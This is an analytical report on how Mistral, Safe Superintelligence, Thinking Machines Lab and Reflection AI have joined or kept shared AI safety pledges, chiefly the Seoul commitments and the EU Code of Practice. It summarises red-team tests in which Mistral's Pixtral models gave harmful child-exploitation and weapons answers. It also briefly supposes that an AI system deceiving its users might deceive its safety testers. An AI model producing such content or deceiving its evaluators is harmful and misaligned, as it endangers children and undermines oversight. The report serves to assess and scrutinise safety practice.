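# How Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI and Mistral have engaged with shared AI safety pledges

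## Which shared safety pledges could a new AI company join?

Since 2023, companies that build advanced AI models have made several shared public pledges about severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. In a shared pledge, several developers make the same safety promise in the same words, usually with a government as host. A company can't rewrite a shared pledge alone, as it can its own policy. The best-known is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also called the Seoul commitments, which sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

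Four younger companies differ widely in their safety branding, meaning how far they present safety as their main purpose in their names, missions and pitches to investors and recruits. They can be compared to see whether stronger safety branding goes along with joining and keeping shared pledges.

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, former researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta, founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. The company sells language models to businesses and governments and releases many of them as open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so nobody can undo its release.

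Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The founders said they would build one product, a safe AI system far more capable than people, without being distracted by other products along the way.

Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both from Google DeepMind, founded Reflection AI in early 2024 and kept the company out of public view until March 2025. It began with agents that write software, then turned to open-weight models and released its first in 2026.

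Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with several former OpenAI colleagues. The company sells Tinker, a service for customising open-weight models, and released open weights of its own in 2026.

### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

In AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories first commit to publishing a safety framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models for severe risks and deciding when to hold back development or release. Eight numbered clauses then set out what each company has to do and explain.

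Under clause I, a company assesses the risks of its models across their whole life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment covers what a model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. It also considers results from outside testers and governments "as appropriate", a phrase that recurs through the text and leaves much to each signatory's discretion.

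Under Clause II, the core of the pledge, the company sets risk thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduces it. The text leaves the choice of thresholds open, but a company might choose, for example, a model's ability to guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen. The company must explain how it arrived at its thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and monitor how close its models are to the thresholds. A definition at the end of the text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which, at least on paper, rules out thresholds too vague to test.

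Under Clause III, the company explains how it will reduce risk, for example by changing the model's behaviour or protecting unreleased model weights against theft. Clause IV covers what happens if those measures fail. The company itself judges whether the remaining risk would stay below its thresholds. It continues development and release only if so, and "in the extreme" it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit with South Korea, put that promise near the top of its press release on 21 May 2024.

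In the remaining clauses, companies promise to keep investing in their ability to do the above (V) and to assign roles and resources for it (VI). They also promise to be public about how they are carrying out the pledge (VII), except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld information with trusted actors such as their home governments. The last clause (VIII) has them explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company could satisfy it by explaining that no outsiders take part.

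Signatories also affirm existing good practices, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and publicly reporting what a model can and cannot do.

The text names no body to check compliance and sets no penalty for breaking the commitments. Companies may change their approach later if they publicly explain why. The text covers only "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A company a year behind the leaders could therefore sign and then argue, with some justification, that few of the clauses apply to its models. The promise to publish a framework is harder to avoid this way because it had a deadline.

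Nine of the sixteen first signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The other seven were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Zhipu from China and Mistral from France.

The official list of signatories in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has grown once, on 7 February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the new signatories as the chipmaker Nvidia, the American startup Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. Magic was a small company working on AI for programmers, so small, young companies could join.

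As of June 2026, the UK page recorded no later update and listed no procedure for joining or closing date. A company can therefore still ask to join, and the four additions are a precedent, but neither host government has publicly promised to accept late signatories. The pledge's only deadline also passed in February 2025, so a company signing now would have to announce its own date to make its commitment as strong as the original signatories'.

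### What the EU code requires, and who sees the results

The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary pledge that providers of general-purpose AI models can sign to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the code to 10 July 2025 and lists chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers whose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale dangers specific to the most capable models. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, helps determine which models fall into this category.

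Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, wrote the safety chapter as ten commitments, and much of it describes a loop that a company goes through before it puts a model on the market. The company first writes a framework. It then identifies the risks of the particular model, and four of them are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. (The Seoul text has no such list. It speaks of severe risks and stops there.)

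For each of the four risks, the company defines measurable capability tiers, at least one of which must be above what the model can currently do. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and adds a safety margin, since tests can miss abilities and users can get round safeguards, before deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

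If the risk is unacceptable, or is expected to become so soon, the company has to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. This requirement is the counterpart of Seoul's clause IV. The company still decides what level of risk is unacceptable, but the EU code requires it to justify that decision in writing to a regulator, the European AI Office, and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

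The loop doesn't fit open-weight models well, because a company can stop offering a model for download but cannot recall the copies people already have. Samwald and colleagues list a staged release, with the parameters withheld at first, among their examples of safeguards. Their rules on protecting a model against theft stop applying once its parameters are public, and never apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download. The code therefore constrains an open-weight developer mainly when it is deciding whether to release a model.

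The code sends its documents to different readers:

| Document | What the AI Office gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The unredacted text, within five business days of the company's final approval | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report: test results, safeguards, reasons for going ahead | The full report by the time the model goes on the market, less anything national security law protects | A summary of results and safeguards, on the same condition |
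| Serious incident report | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No publication duty |
| Detailed records of the model's architecture, tests and safeguards | On request | No publication duty |

The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the model report up to 15 business days late, if the company sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The deadline for reporting an incident is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's parameters, and ten days for a death.

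A signatory could do everything the code requires and still publish very little. Signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" for dealing with systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish anything about a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and must raise no materially different danger. The reference can be any model that was on the market before July 2025, as long as the company understands well enough how it works and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, the main deliverable is a published framework, and no regulator receives the rest.

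To sign the code, a senior executive completes a form and emails it to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, there is no deadline, a "potential future provider" may also sign, and any signatory may withdraw at any time. A company that has no systemic-risk model and no plan to build one may still sign the safety chapter if it names the models that the chapter will cover. Smaller companies may put less detail in their model reports. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act by other means, so not signing doesn't prove that it has escaped or neglected its duties. The Commission warns, however, that such a company may get more requests for information and for access to its models.

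In September 2026, the Commission's list included Mistral among 21 signatories of the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI were not on the list.

### The pledges of 2026

India hosted the next summit in the series in February 2026, and its pledge had little to do with severe risk. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that companies committed to publish anonymised, aggregated figures on how people use their AI systems, to help researchers and officials understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They also committed to strengthen the testing of their systems in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, complained that attendees had urgently discussed loss of control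 and national security informally, but that the official outcome left out both. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it was a good sign that companies had made any commitments.

Brakel's complaint is hard to rebut from the wording of the two Indian promises. A company could keep both in full without ever testing a model for a dangerous ability, so whether it signed is weak evidence of its attitude to severe risk.

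The full list of signatories is also uncertain. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, named eleven firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket. Asianet Newsable counted thirteen. None of the four companies is among the eleven. If the count of thirteen is right, two signatories are unnamed, and Mistral could be one of them, since Mensch gave a keynote at the summit. Signatories are due to publish their usage figures by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027.

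Three more pledges followed in the autumn. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published a White House accord with six signatories. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord came out of a roundtable between the president and the companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, with provisions on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) interprets it as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the major developers. Younger American companies such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab did not sign, but it would be unfair to count that against them because the event gathered the largest firms.

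The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 drew a more mixed group. The signatories reaffirmed a common interest in advanced AI that is safe and widely available (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). They added that no single state, company or international body can manage the risks alone (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026, the Dutch government's copy). Ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). Several of these are startups that train no frontier language models, so entry was fairly open. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but agreed on no shared risk limits, and the French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacked force.

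The most recent pledge is the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* on 4 December 2026 that the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. That list may not be complete, so it was still unclear on 6 December whether any of the four companies had signed.

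### Founding dates against openings

A company cannot sign a pledge before it is founded and is unlikely to sign one while it is avoiding publicity, so the comparison has to start with the pledges each company could have signed.

| Date | Opening to sign | Signed, of the four | Public by then, but not a signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Mistral | None |
| 7 February 2025 | Four additions to the Seoul list | Mistral already on it | Safe Superintelligence |
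| 10 July 2025 onwards | EU Code of Practice | Mistral | The other three (list of September 2026) |
| 19 February 2026 | India commitments | None among the eleven known names | Uncertain, as two names are missing |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | None | All four |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call | Mistral | The other three |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | None among the five known names | Uncertain |

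Safe Superintelligence was announced about a month after the Seoul summit, so it cannot fairly be blamed for not signing there. Its absence from the companies added in February 2025 is harder to excuse. By then it had been publicly known for over seven months, its founders were among the best-known people in the field, and a startup as small as Magic had got onto the list. It had no product and may have thought a pledge about frontier models was premature. But the Seoul pledge covers development as well as release, and a company that aims to build superintelligence can hardly argue that its models will never reach the frontier.

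Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI have a better excuse for not having joined the Seoul pledge. Thinking Machines Lab went public on 18 February 2025, eleven days after the list of signatories grew and a week after the Paris summit. Reflection AI existed at the time of the Seoul summit but was still unannounced, and it launched publicly a month after the list last changed. Since launching, neither company has had a chance to join, other than by writing to the British or South Korean government to ask.

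That excuse does not apply to the EU code. All three companies were publicly known when it appeared, all three could sign as existing or future providers, and the form has stayed open since. However, the code exists to help companies comply with European law, so a company that offers no model in Europe gains little from it. This is a fair defence for Safe Superintelligence while it sells nothing, but a weaker one for the two companies that released open weights in 2026, since people in Europe can download those too. It is less clear what a latecomer would have to do to join the Paris Call or the Dumfries House Principles.

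Any company can also follow the terms of the Seoul text at any time without signing it. It can publish a framework, set thresholds and promise to halt, all without a government's agreement. Comparing companies only by their signatures would miss these steps and would give full credit to a company that signed and then did nothing.

### Joining, publishing and honouring

It therefore helps to distinguish between joining a shared pledge, publishing a safety framework and keeping the promises made in either, and to look for separate evidence of each.

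A company joins a pledge by signing it. Praising the pledge does not count, and neither does belonging to an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which a company can enter without signing any of the pledges above. The best evidence of signing is the company's name on the list kept by the pledge's host. The date of the list matters because signatories change. Between the European Commission's list of April 2026 and its list of September, eight names disappeared and one was added. A news report can show that the firms it names have signed, but it can show that another firm has not signed only if it gives the full list.

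Publishing here means issuing a safety framework that anyone can read. The evidence is a dated document in the company's name that deals with severe risks, sets thresholds, and states what the company will do when a model reaches one. A usage policy for customers does not count, nor does a technical report with a page on safety tests. Some cases are borderline. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a tracker by a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed twelve frameworks from companies on the Seoul list, including one from xAI labelled "Draft". It named six signatories that had published none, including Mistral. It treated IBM, which had summarised its existing governance practices, separately. A framework that a company files only with the AI Office does not count as published, because outsiders cannot read it.

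Honouring means doing what the pledge or framework says, and it is by far the hardest to establish. Promises with a deadline, such as publishing a framework by the Paris summit, are easy to check. Others produce evidence around a release, such as test results for each risk that the framework names, a statement of whether the model reached a threshold, or a report from an outside evaluator who had real access. The promise to halt is the hardest to check. If a company drops a dangerous model, the public may never hear of it, and if it releases one after judging the risk acceptable, outsiders usually see the conclusion but not the evidence. Breaches are therefore easier to show than compliance, and a company that has released nothing has had few occasions to publicly keep or break its promises.

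## Has Mistral kept the pledges it signed?

Mistral is the only one of the four companies that has faced a deadline under a shared safety pledge, and it missed that deadline. At the Seoul summit, it promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. By 6 December 2026, almost 22 months later, there was still no sign of one.

The best evidence for this is METR's tracker. In March 2025, a few weeks after the summit, METR listed Mistral among six signatories without a framework. METR's December 2025 copy lists the same six: Mistral, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. In the meantime, xAI had replaced its draft with a finished policy. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, likewise counted twelve companies with published frameworks. A copy of METR's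 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* saved in June 2026 also names twelve companies, not including Mistral. That copy cites policy versions from 2025, though, so METR may not have looked for new frameworks in 2026. Mistral could have published a framework this year that METR didn't list, but it would probably have announced a safety document that was overdue.

Writing a safety framework need not have taken Mistral much work. The Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds and sets no minimum length. Cohere, which like Mistral sells language models mainly to businesses, published a framework, and so did Magic, which is far smaller. METR also wrote sample frameworks for companies to adapt, including one for "pre-frontier" developers and another (METR, 2025) based on the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice, which Mistral has signed.

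Most of the other Seoul promises depend on this document. Outsiders can't judge whether a Mistral model has crossed a risk threshold if Mistral has published no thresholds, and the promise to halt "in the extreme" means little until the company says what counts as extreme. Mistral also doesn't seem to have publicly explained a change of approach, which the Seoul text would have allowed.

### What Mistral published with its models

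A company might test its models carefully but never get round to writing the framework. If so, there should be some evidence of that testing when it releases a model.

Mistral disclosed little about safety when it released Medium 3 through its online service in May 2025. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), reviewed the company's public documents and found no list of the risks Mistral had considered during development, no results of risk tests, no named outside evaluator and no threshold for delaying or blocking a release. It did find measures against theft of the model's weights and an optional "safe mode" for customers who build on Mistral's models. The report scored only disclosure, so Mistral may have run tests that it didn't publish.

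The same researchers noticed that Mistral's terms of service forbid users to perform "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its products, though they credited Mistral with being clear about it. The ban is hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, in which signatories affirm the practice of encouraging outsiders to find and report weaknesses. It has less practical effect on open-weight models, which researchers can run and attack on their own computers.

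Mistral released Large 3, an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters, on 2 December 2025. In the announcement, Mistral directed customers to technical documentation on its AI Governance Hub, a section of its legal website. The European Open Source AI Index, which records how open such releases are, found no preprint or peer-reviewed paper for the model and no information about its training data.

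In August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight safety classifier, which is a model that sorts text and images into harmful and harmless. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* reports that it outperforms classifiers up to seven times its size. Businesses can use it to filter what goes into and comes out of a chatbot. It does not prevent misuse by someone who downloads a Mistral model for that purpose, because that person will leave the filter off.

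Large 4 was the first release with a visible testing period. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and said that, before it released the weights, cybersecurity firms, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team a version with less moderation and stronger cyber abilities. Testing a less restricted version can show what the model is able to do, as well as what it will agree to do. The arrangement also resembles the staged release that the EU code gives as an example of a safeguard. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the release of the weights to 29 October, so the testers had 23 days.

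Mistral kept training the model during those 23 days. According to Mistral's post on the weights, another three weeks of reinforcement learning brought "massive improvements" in coding and defensive cybersecurity, and the model's score on one coding benchmark rose from 28% to 41%. Unless Mistral kept sending its testers new versions, they spent part of the period examining a weaker model than the one it released. This matters more because Mistral can't withdraw the weights after releasing them.

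The safety figure Mistral featured in the post is a refusal rate. Large 4 refused 96.6% of the cyber-related prompts in three public collections of harmful requests, compared with 95% for the preview and about half for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, a rival open model. This is a good result for the model as Mistral ships it, but much weaker evidence about what people will do with the weights, because anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing. The figure also covers only cyber requests, not biological or chemical weapons, which are central to most companies' frameworks.

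The French trade magazine LeMagIT judged in *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) that releasing the weights of Mistral Large 4 revealed little about the model's strengths and flaws. It added that independent tests supported the company's statements about cybersecurity but also exposed weaknesses in programming.

So Mistral did more before releasing Large 4 than it had publicly shown for Medium 3. But it is hard to say whether it did enough, because the company has never published the standard a model must meet before release.

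### Was Mistral at the frontier?

Mistral's best excuse is that the Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, and it probably had none for most of the period. In a July 2025 statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who oversaw the drafting of the EU code named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as examples of the most advanced on the European market. Even Large 4 is some way behind the leaders in general ability. In a blind comparison of coding answers that Mistral itself published, graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78% of prompts.

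This is a reasonable excuse for not meeting some of the clauses, because a company without a frontier model has none to test before release or to withhold.

Being behind the leading companies is a poor excuse for Mistral's missing framework. A framework is a plan that a company makes before its models become dangerous. Signatories of the Seoul text agreed to monitor how close their models are to the thresholds, and they can only do that if they set the thresholds early. Mistral's position should have made the framework easier to write, because it could have said what it would do later without delaying anything now. Other signatories that few people would place at the frontier, such as Naver and G42, published theirs. And if Mistral believed in May 2024 that the pledge didn't apply to it, it accepted public credit for a promise it didn't expect to act on.

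Mistral's own descriptions of its work also weaken any argument that it need not produce a safety document because its models are not frontier models. Its documentation called Medium 3 a "frontier-class" model. In a policy paper, Mistral wrote that it had "built a frontier AI company in Europe", and the launch post for Large 4 has a section headed "Frontier performance". However, advertising copy is weak evidence of what a model can do, and "frontier" may not mean the same thing there as in the Seoul text.

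By October 2026 the excuse had a more serious problem because Large 4 is very good at hacking. Mistral reported that its preview ranked among the top five models on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, an independent test of how well models find and fix security flaws in real software. The preview scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a part of the index that involves reproducing a real vulnerability and then patching it. It also solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from security competitions.

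Large 4's 82% score somewhat overstates its skill relative to leading closed models. Mistral acknowledged that models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on the same test because they refused to do it. But a skilled model that complies can pose a more severe risk than a more skilled one that refuses. Mistral argues that this willingness is a benefit, because defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and attackers already get round the refusals of closed models. This is a serious argument, and it belongs in a safety framework, along with a statement of how much offensive ability would be too much to release.

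Mistral has a better defence, which is that the release added little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what other available models and tools already pose. In the comparison published with the weights, Large 4 scored 51% on the cyber index, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, another open-weight model, scored 57%. An attacker who wanted a capable open model for hacking therefore already had one. The comparison covers only cyber ability. It supports releasing Large 4, but Mistral has published no rules for deciding whether to release its next model.

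### The EU code, seen from outside

Mistral's conduct under the EU Code of Practice is harder to fault, partly because so little of it is visible. Mistral signed the whole code, including the safety and security chapter, within weeks of its publication. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, listed Mistral among the signatories in August 2025.

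The safety chapter has required something of Mistral only if one of its models carries systemic risk. Mistral's own labels suggest that it thinks none of its earlier models do. On the AI Governance Hub, it labels Large 3, Medium 3.0, Medium 3.1 and Medium 3.5 (which dates from April 2026) as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk.

If the labels are right, the chapter requires no model report for these models, so the lack of one is consistent with full compliance. If one of the models does carry systemic risk, Mistral must give the AI Office a framework and a report, but it might comply fully without making any part of them public. The public would also see nothing if Mistral was required to send the documents and never did. Because an outsider can't tell these situations apart, the lack of published documents is not evidence that Mistral broke the code or that it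 kept it.

Figures for training compute would help, because the AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. The Stanford researchers found no such figure for Medium 3. For Large 4 a rough estimate is possible. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors. If each did about 10^15 useful operations a second, which is around 40% of its rated speed, then together they would pass 10^25 in about a month:

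10^25 ÷ (3,800 × 10^15) ≈ 2.6 million seconds ≈ 30 days

The model's size gives a second way to estimate its training compute. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens, which some large open models had reached in 2025. Neither estimate proves that Large 4 is over the threshold, since both depend on how long Mistral trained it and on how much text. But a trillion-parameter flagship could easily exceed it, in which case the safety chapter would apply to Mistral in full.

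The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, so it may already know the answer.

The documents Mistral has published in response to the Act include a summary of the data it used to train Ministral 3, a family of small models from December 2025. Mistral last updated the summary for the smallest model on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin graded this summary C in *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), with about 58% for transparency and 59% for usefulness. The summary mostly followed the official template, but it gave less detail than the template requires and did not list the websites Mistral had crawled. It is limited evidence of how much Mistral discloses when the law requires it, and it has no bearing on severe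 risks.

### Child safety and the Pixtral tests

Mistral has also joined a narrower pledge, against the use of AI for child sexual abuse. Two American nonprofits organised it in 2024: Thorn, which builds technology to protect children, and All Tech Is Human, which promotes responsible technology. Mistral's *Child abuse prevention* sets out the commitments in full, and they are more specific than anything in the Seoul text. Mistral promises to stress-test its models for abusive content throughout development, fix any problems before hosting a model, and assess the models it already hosts. It also promises to include a child-safety section in its model cards (the information sheets that accompany models) and to report publicly on its progress. The page looks unfinished, as it still has a placeholder where it should refer readers to Thorn's summary of the measures.

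In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, an American security company, published tests that cast doubt on how well Mistral was keeping these promises. Its *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) covers two Mistral models, Pixtral-Large and the smaller Pixtral-12b, which take in images and text and reply in text. Enkrypt tried to get harmful answers from them about child sexual exploitation and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and compared the results with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It rated the Mistral models' risk "very high" in both areas. According to Euronews (2025), Enkrypt reached Pixtral-Large through Amazon's cloud service and Pixtral-12b through Mistral. On average, Enkrypt found Pixtral-Large 60 times more vulnerable to producing child exploitation content than either American model. Since both Mistral models write only text, this content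 would be things like grooming messages, which Mistral's own definition of exploitation material covers.

The 60-fold ratio alone doesn't show how often either model failed. If GPT-4o gave harmful answers to one prompt in a hundred, Pixtral-Large would have done so for 60 in a hundred, which would be appalling. If GPT-4o failed once in a thousand, Pixtral-Large would have failed 6 times in a hundred, which is bad but a different kind of problem. Enkrypt also has a commercial interest in alarming results, since the download page for its *Multimodal Mistral Safety Report* (2025) advertises products for detecting, removing and monitoring AI risks. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the tests, but not to dismiss them, especially as Enkrypt ran the comparison against two named rivals and anyone with access to the models could have checked it.

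In the reply that Euronews printed, Mistral did not dispute the findings. It called red-teaming for child abuse material "essential work", said it was partnering with Thorn on the topic, and promised to study the report in detail. But a Thorn spokesperson told Euronews that Thorn was not then working with Mistral on any red-teaming, although the two were in discussions. Mistral may have had their wider partnership in mind, but someone who read only its reply would have believed that Thorn was helping to test the models.

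None of this proves that Mistral skipped the stress tests it had promised. It might have run them and missed what Enkrypt found, or seen the problem and judged its fixes good enough. Either way, Mistral was selling models with a weakness that the pledge was meant to catch. The promises about disclosure are easier to check, and Mistral did not do well on them either. For Medium 3, which came out the same month, the Stanford CRFM researchers found broad statements about child abuse material but no description of specific measures against it.

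The weapons results are harder to interpret. Most frameworks would count text about a nerve agent as a severe risk only if it gave someone help that they couldn't find elsewhere. If Mistral had published a framework, readers could have compared Enkrypt's results with the kinds of help the company regards as intolerable.

### Lobbying on the AI Act

While it was signing pledges, Mistral was also trying to lighten the EU's AI Act, the law behind one of them. In late 2023, as the EU was finishing the Act, Mensch argued publicly that it should regulate the uses of AI, much as the EU regulates the safety of other products, and not the underlying models. In July 2025 he joined the heads of more than forty other European companies in an open letter asking for a two-year pause in major parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models. They said unclear and overlapping rules put European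 firms at a disadvantage. The EU code came out a week later, and Mistral signed it.

That isn't really a contradiction, because the code was a way to comply with duties that were coming anyway. ALLAI expected signatories to face fewer audits and simpler requests for information, so a company that wanted less paperwork had good reason to sign.

Mistral set out its case at greater length in a policy playbook that was online by April 2026. In the foreword, Mensch warns that Europe has become reliant on foreign technology and risks a "diminished voice on the global stage". The company wants the EU to remove overlaps between the AI Act and its other digital laws, and to let firms report incidents through a single platform. It also wants new rules to apply only once the standards and guidelines for following them exist, so if the officials writing the standards were late, the law would be delayed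 too. Mistral says it wants to simplify the rules without giving up their goals, and some of its requests would help regulators too. For instance, it asks the EU to define the thresholds for systemic risk, which would make it easier to tell whether a model like Large 4 falls under the safety chapter.

Mistral's case also rests on open models. It presents releasing weights as a way for businesses and public institutions to own and control the AI they depend on, without needing an American or Chinese supplier's permission. Rules on models are awkward for Mistral because it can't supervise what people do with a model they have downloaded, so it would rather the law dealt with those people directly. But this leaves the decision to release a model entirely to the developer, and punishing the user afterwards can't undo some harms.

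Lobbying against a law does not break a voluntary pledge, and a company can believe both that the AI Act is badly designed and that severe risks are real. But the case for lighter rules on models is stronger if developers keep their voluntary promises, and Mistral has not kept the only one it made with a deadline.

Mensch has shown little sympathy for the safety debate in the United States. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told CNBC at the end of September 2026 that the debate had served as a cover for his rivals' negligence, and that Mistral would not slow down. Six weeks later Mistral signed the Paris Call. According to Stanciuc, President Macron said that the participants had committed to more independent and public evaluation of the risks of the most advanced models, and to sharing warnings after serious incidents. In the text published by the Élysée,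 the signatories say the Seoul commitments helped lay the groundwork, and promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models on "existing frameworks". Mistral had no framework of its own to contribute. It had also released the weights of Large 4 eleven days before signing, so its next major model will be the first real test of whether it means to keep this promise.

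## What has Safe Superintelligence committed to in public?

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is not known to have signed any shared safety pledge. It is missing from the Seoul list, both in AGORA's copy of the original and among the additions MLex reported on 7 February 2025. It is also missing from the EU code's September 2026 list and from that autumn's White House accord and Paris Call. These lists don't show whether anyone asked SSI to sign.

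SSI's only public commitments are those it has made on its own, in a founding statement of just over 200 words, a few interviews and a handful of announcements.

### The founding statement

Sutskever, Gross and Levy announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) on 19 June 2024. According to Fortune (2024), they wrote on its website that safe superintelligence was their mission, their name and their whole product plan. The fuller text, which was still on SSI's website in August 2025, contains five statements that could count as commitments.

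| What SSI said | What would break it | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| It has "one goal and one product" | Releasing some other product first | Yes, and SSI has released none |
| Its team, investors and business model all serve that goal | Investors pushing for something else | Only if someone involved talked |
| It plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" | Choosing to go slower | No |
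| Its safety "always remains ahead" | Building a model it can't reliably control | Probably not before something went wrong |
| Its business model insulates safety from short-term commercial pressure | Cutting safety work to please investors or customers | Hardly, as SSI hasn't explained the arrangement |

The promise to keep safety ahead is the most important of these, and SSI has given no way to check it. Checking it would require measuring how capable a model is and how well the company can control it, then specifying how much control each level of capability requires. Risk thresholds do roughly this. For example, SSI could commit not to train a model past a certain level of hacking ability until its defences against model theft have passed an outside test. Currently, SSI could decide that safety was ahead in almost any circumstances, and nobody outside the company could show otherwise.

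The promise of insulation from commercial pressure is a little easier to assess. A company with no customers has the advantage of not having to rush out a product to keep them, but it still has investors. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported an estimate that some of them were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch. The Israeli newspaper didn't say who had made the estimate, so it is weak evidence, though people who had put in billions of dollars would probably ask for progress at some point.

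Sutskever explained what he meant by "safe" in an interview with Bloomberg at the time of the launch. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes him as saying "safe like nuclear safety", as opposed to "trust and safety", the internet industry's term for moderating content. Slashdot's *OpenAI Co-Founder Ilya Sutskever Launches Venture For Safe Superintelligence* reproduces another passage from Bloomberg, in which he said that at the most basic level the system should not "harm humanity at a large scale".

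GZERO Media objected that a system could count as safe under this definition even if it was racially biased, made up answers or deceived its users. The objection is fair for bias and ordinary mistakes, but even a narrow definition of safety has to cover deception, because a system that deceives its users might also deceive the people testing it for catastrophic risks. The Seoul commitments are also mainly about severe risks, so SSI's definition doesn't prevent it from signing them.

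The comparison with nuclear safety leaves out the important fact that a reactor's operator normally has to satisfy a regulator before switching it on. SSI hasn't said who, if anyone, it would have to satisfy before training or releasing a superintelligence.

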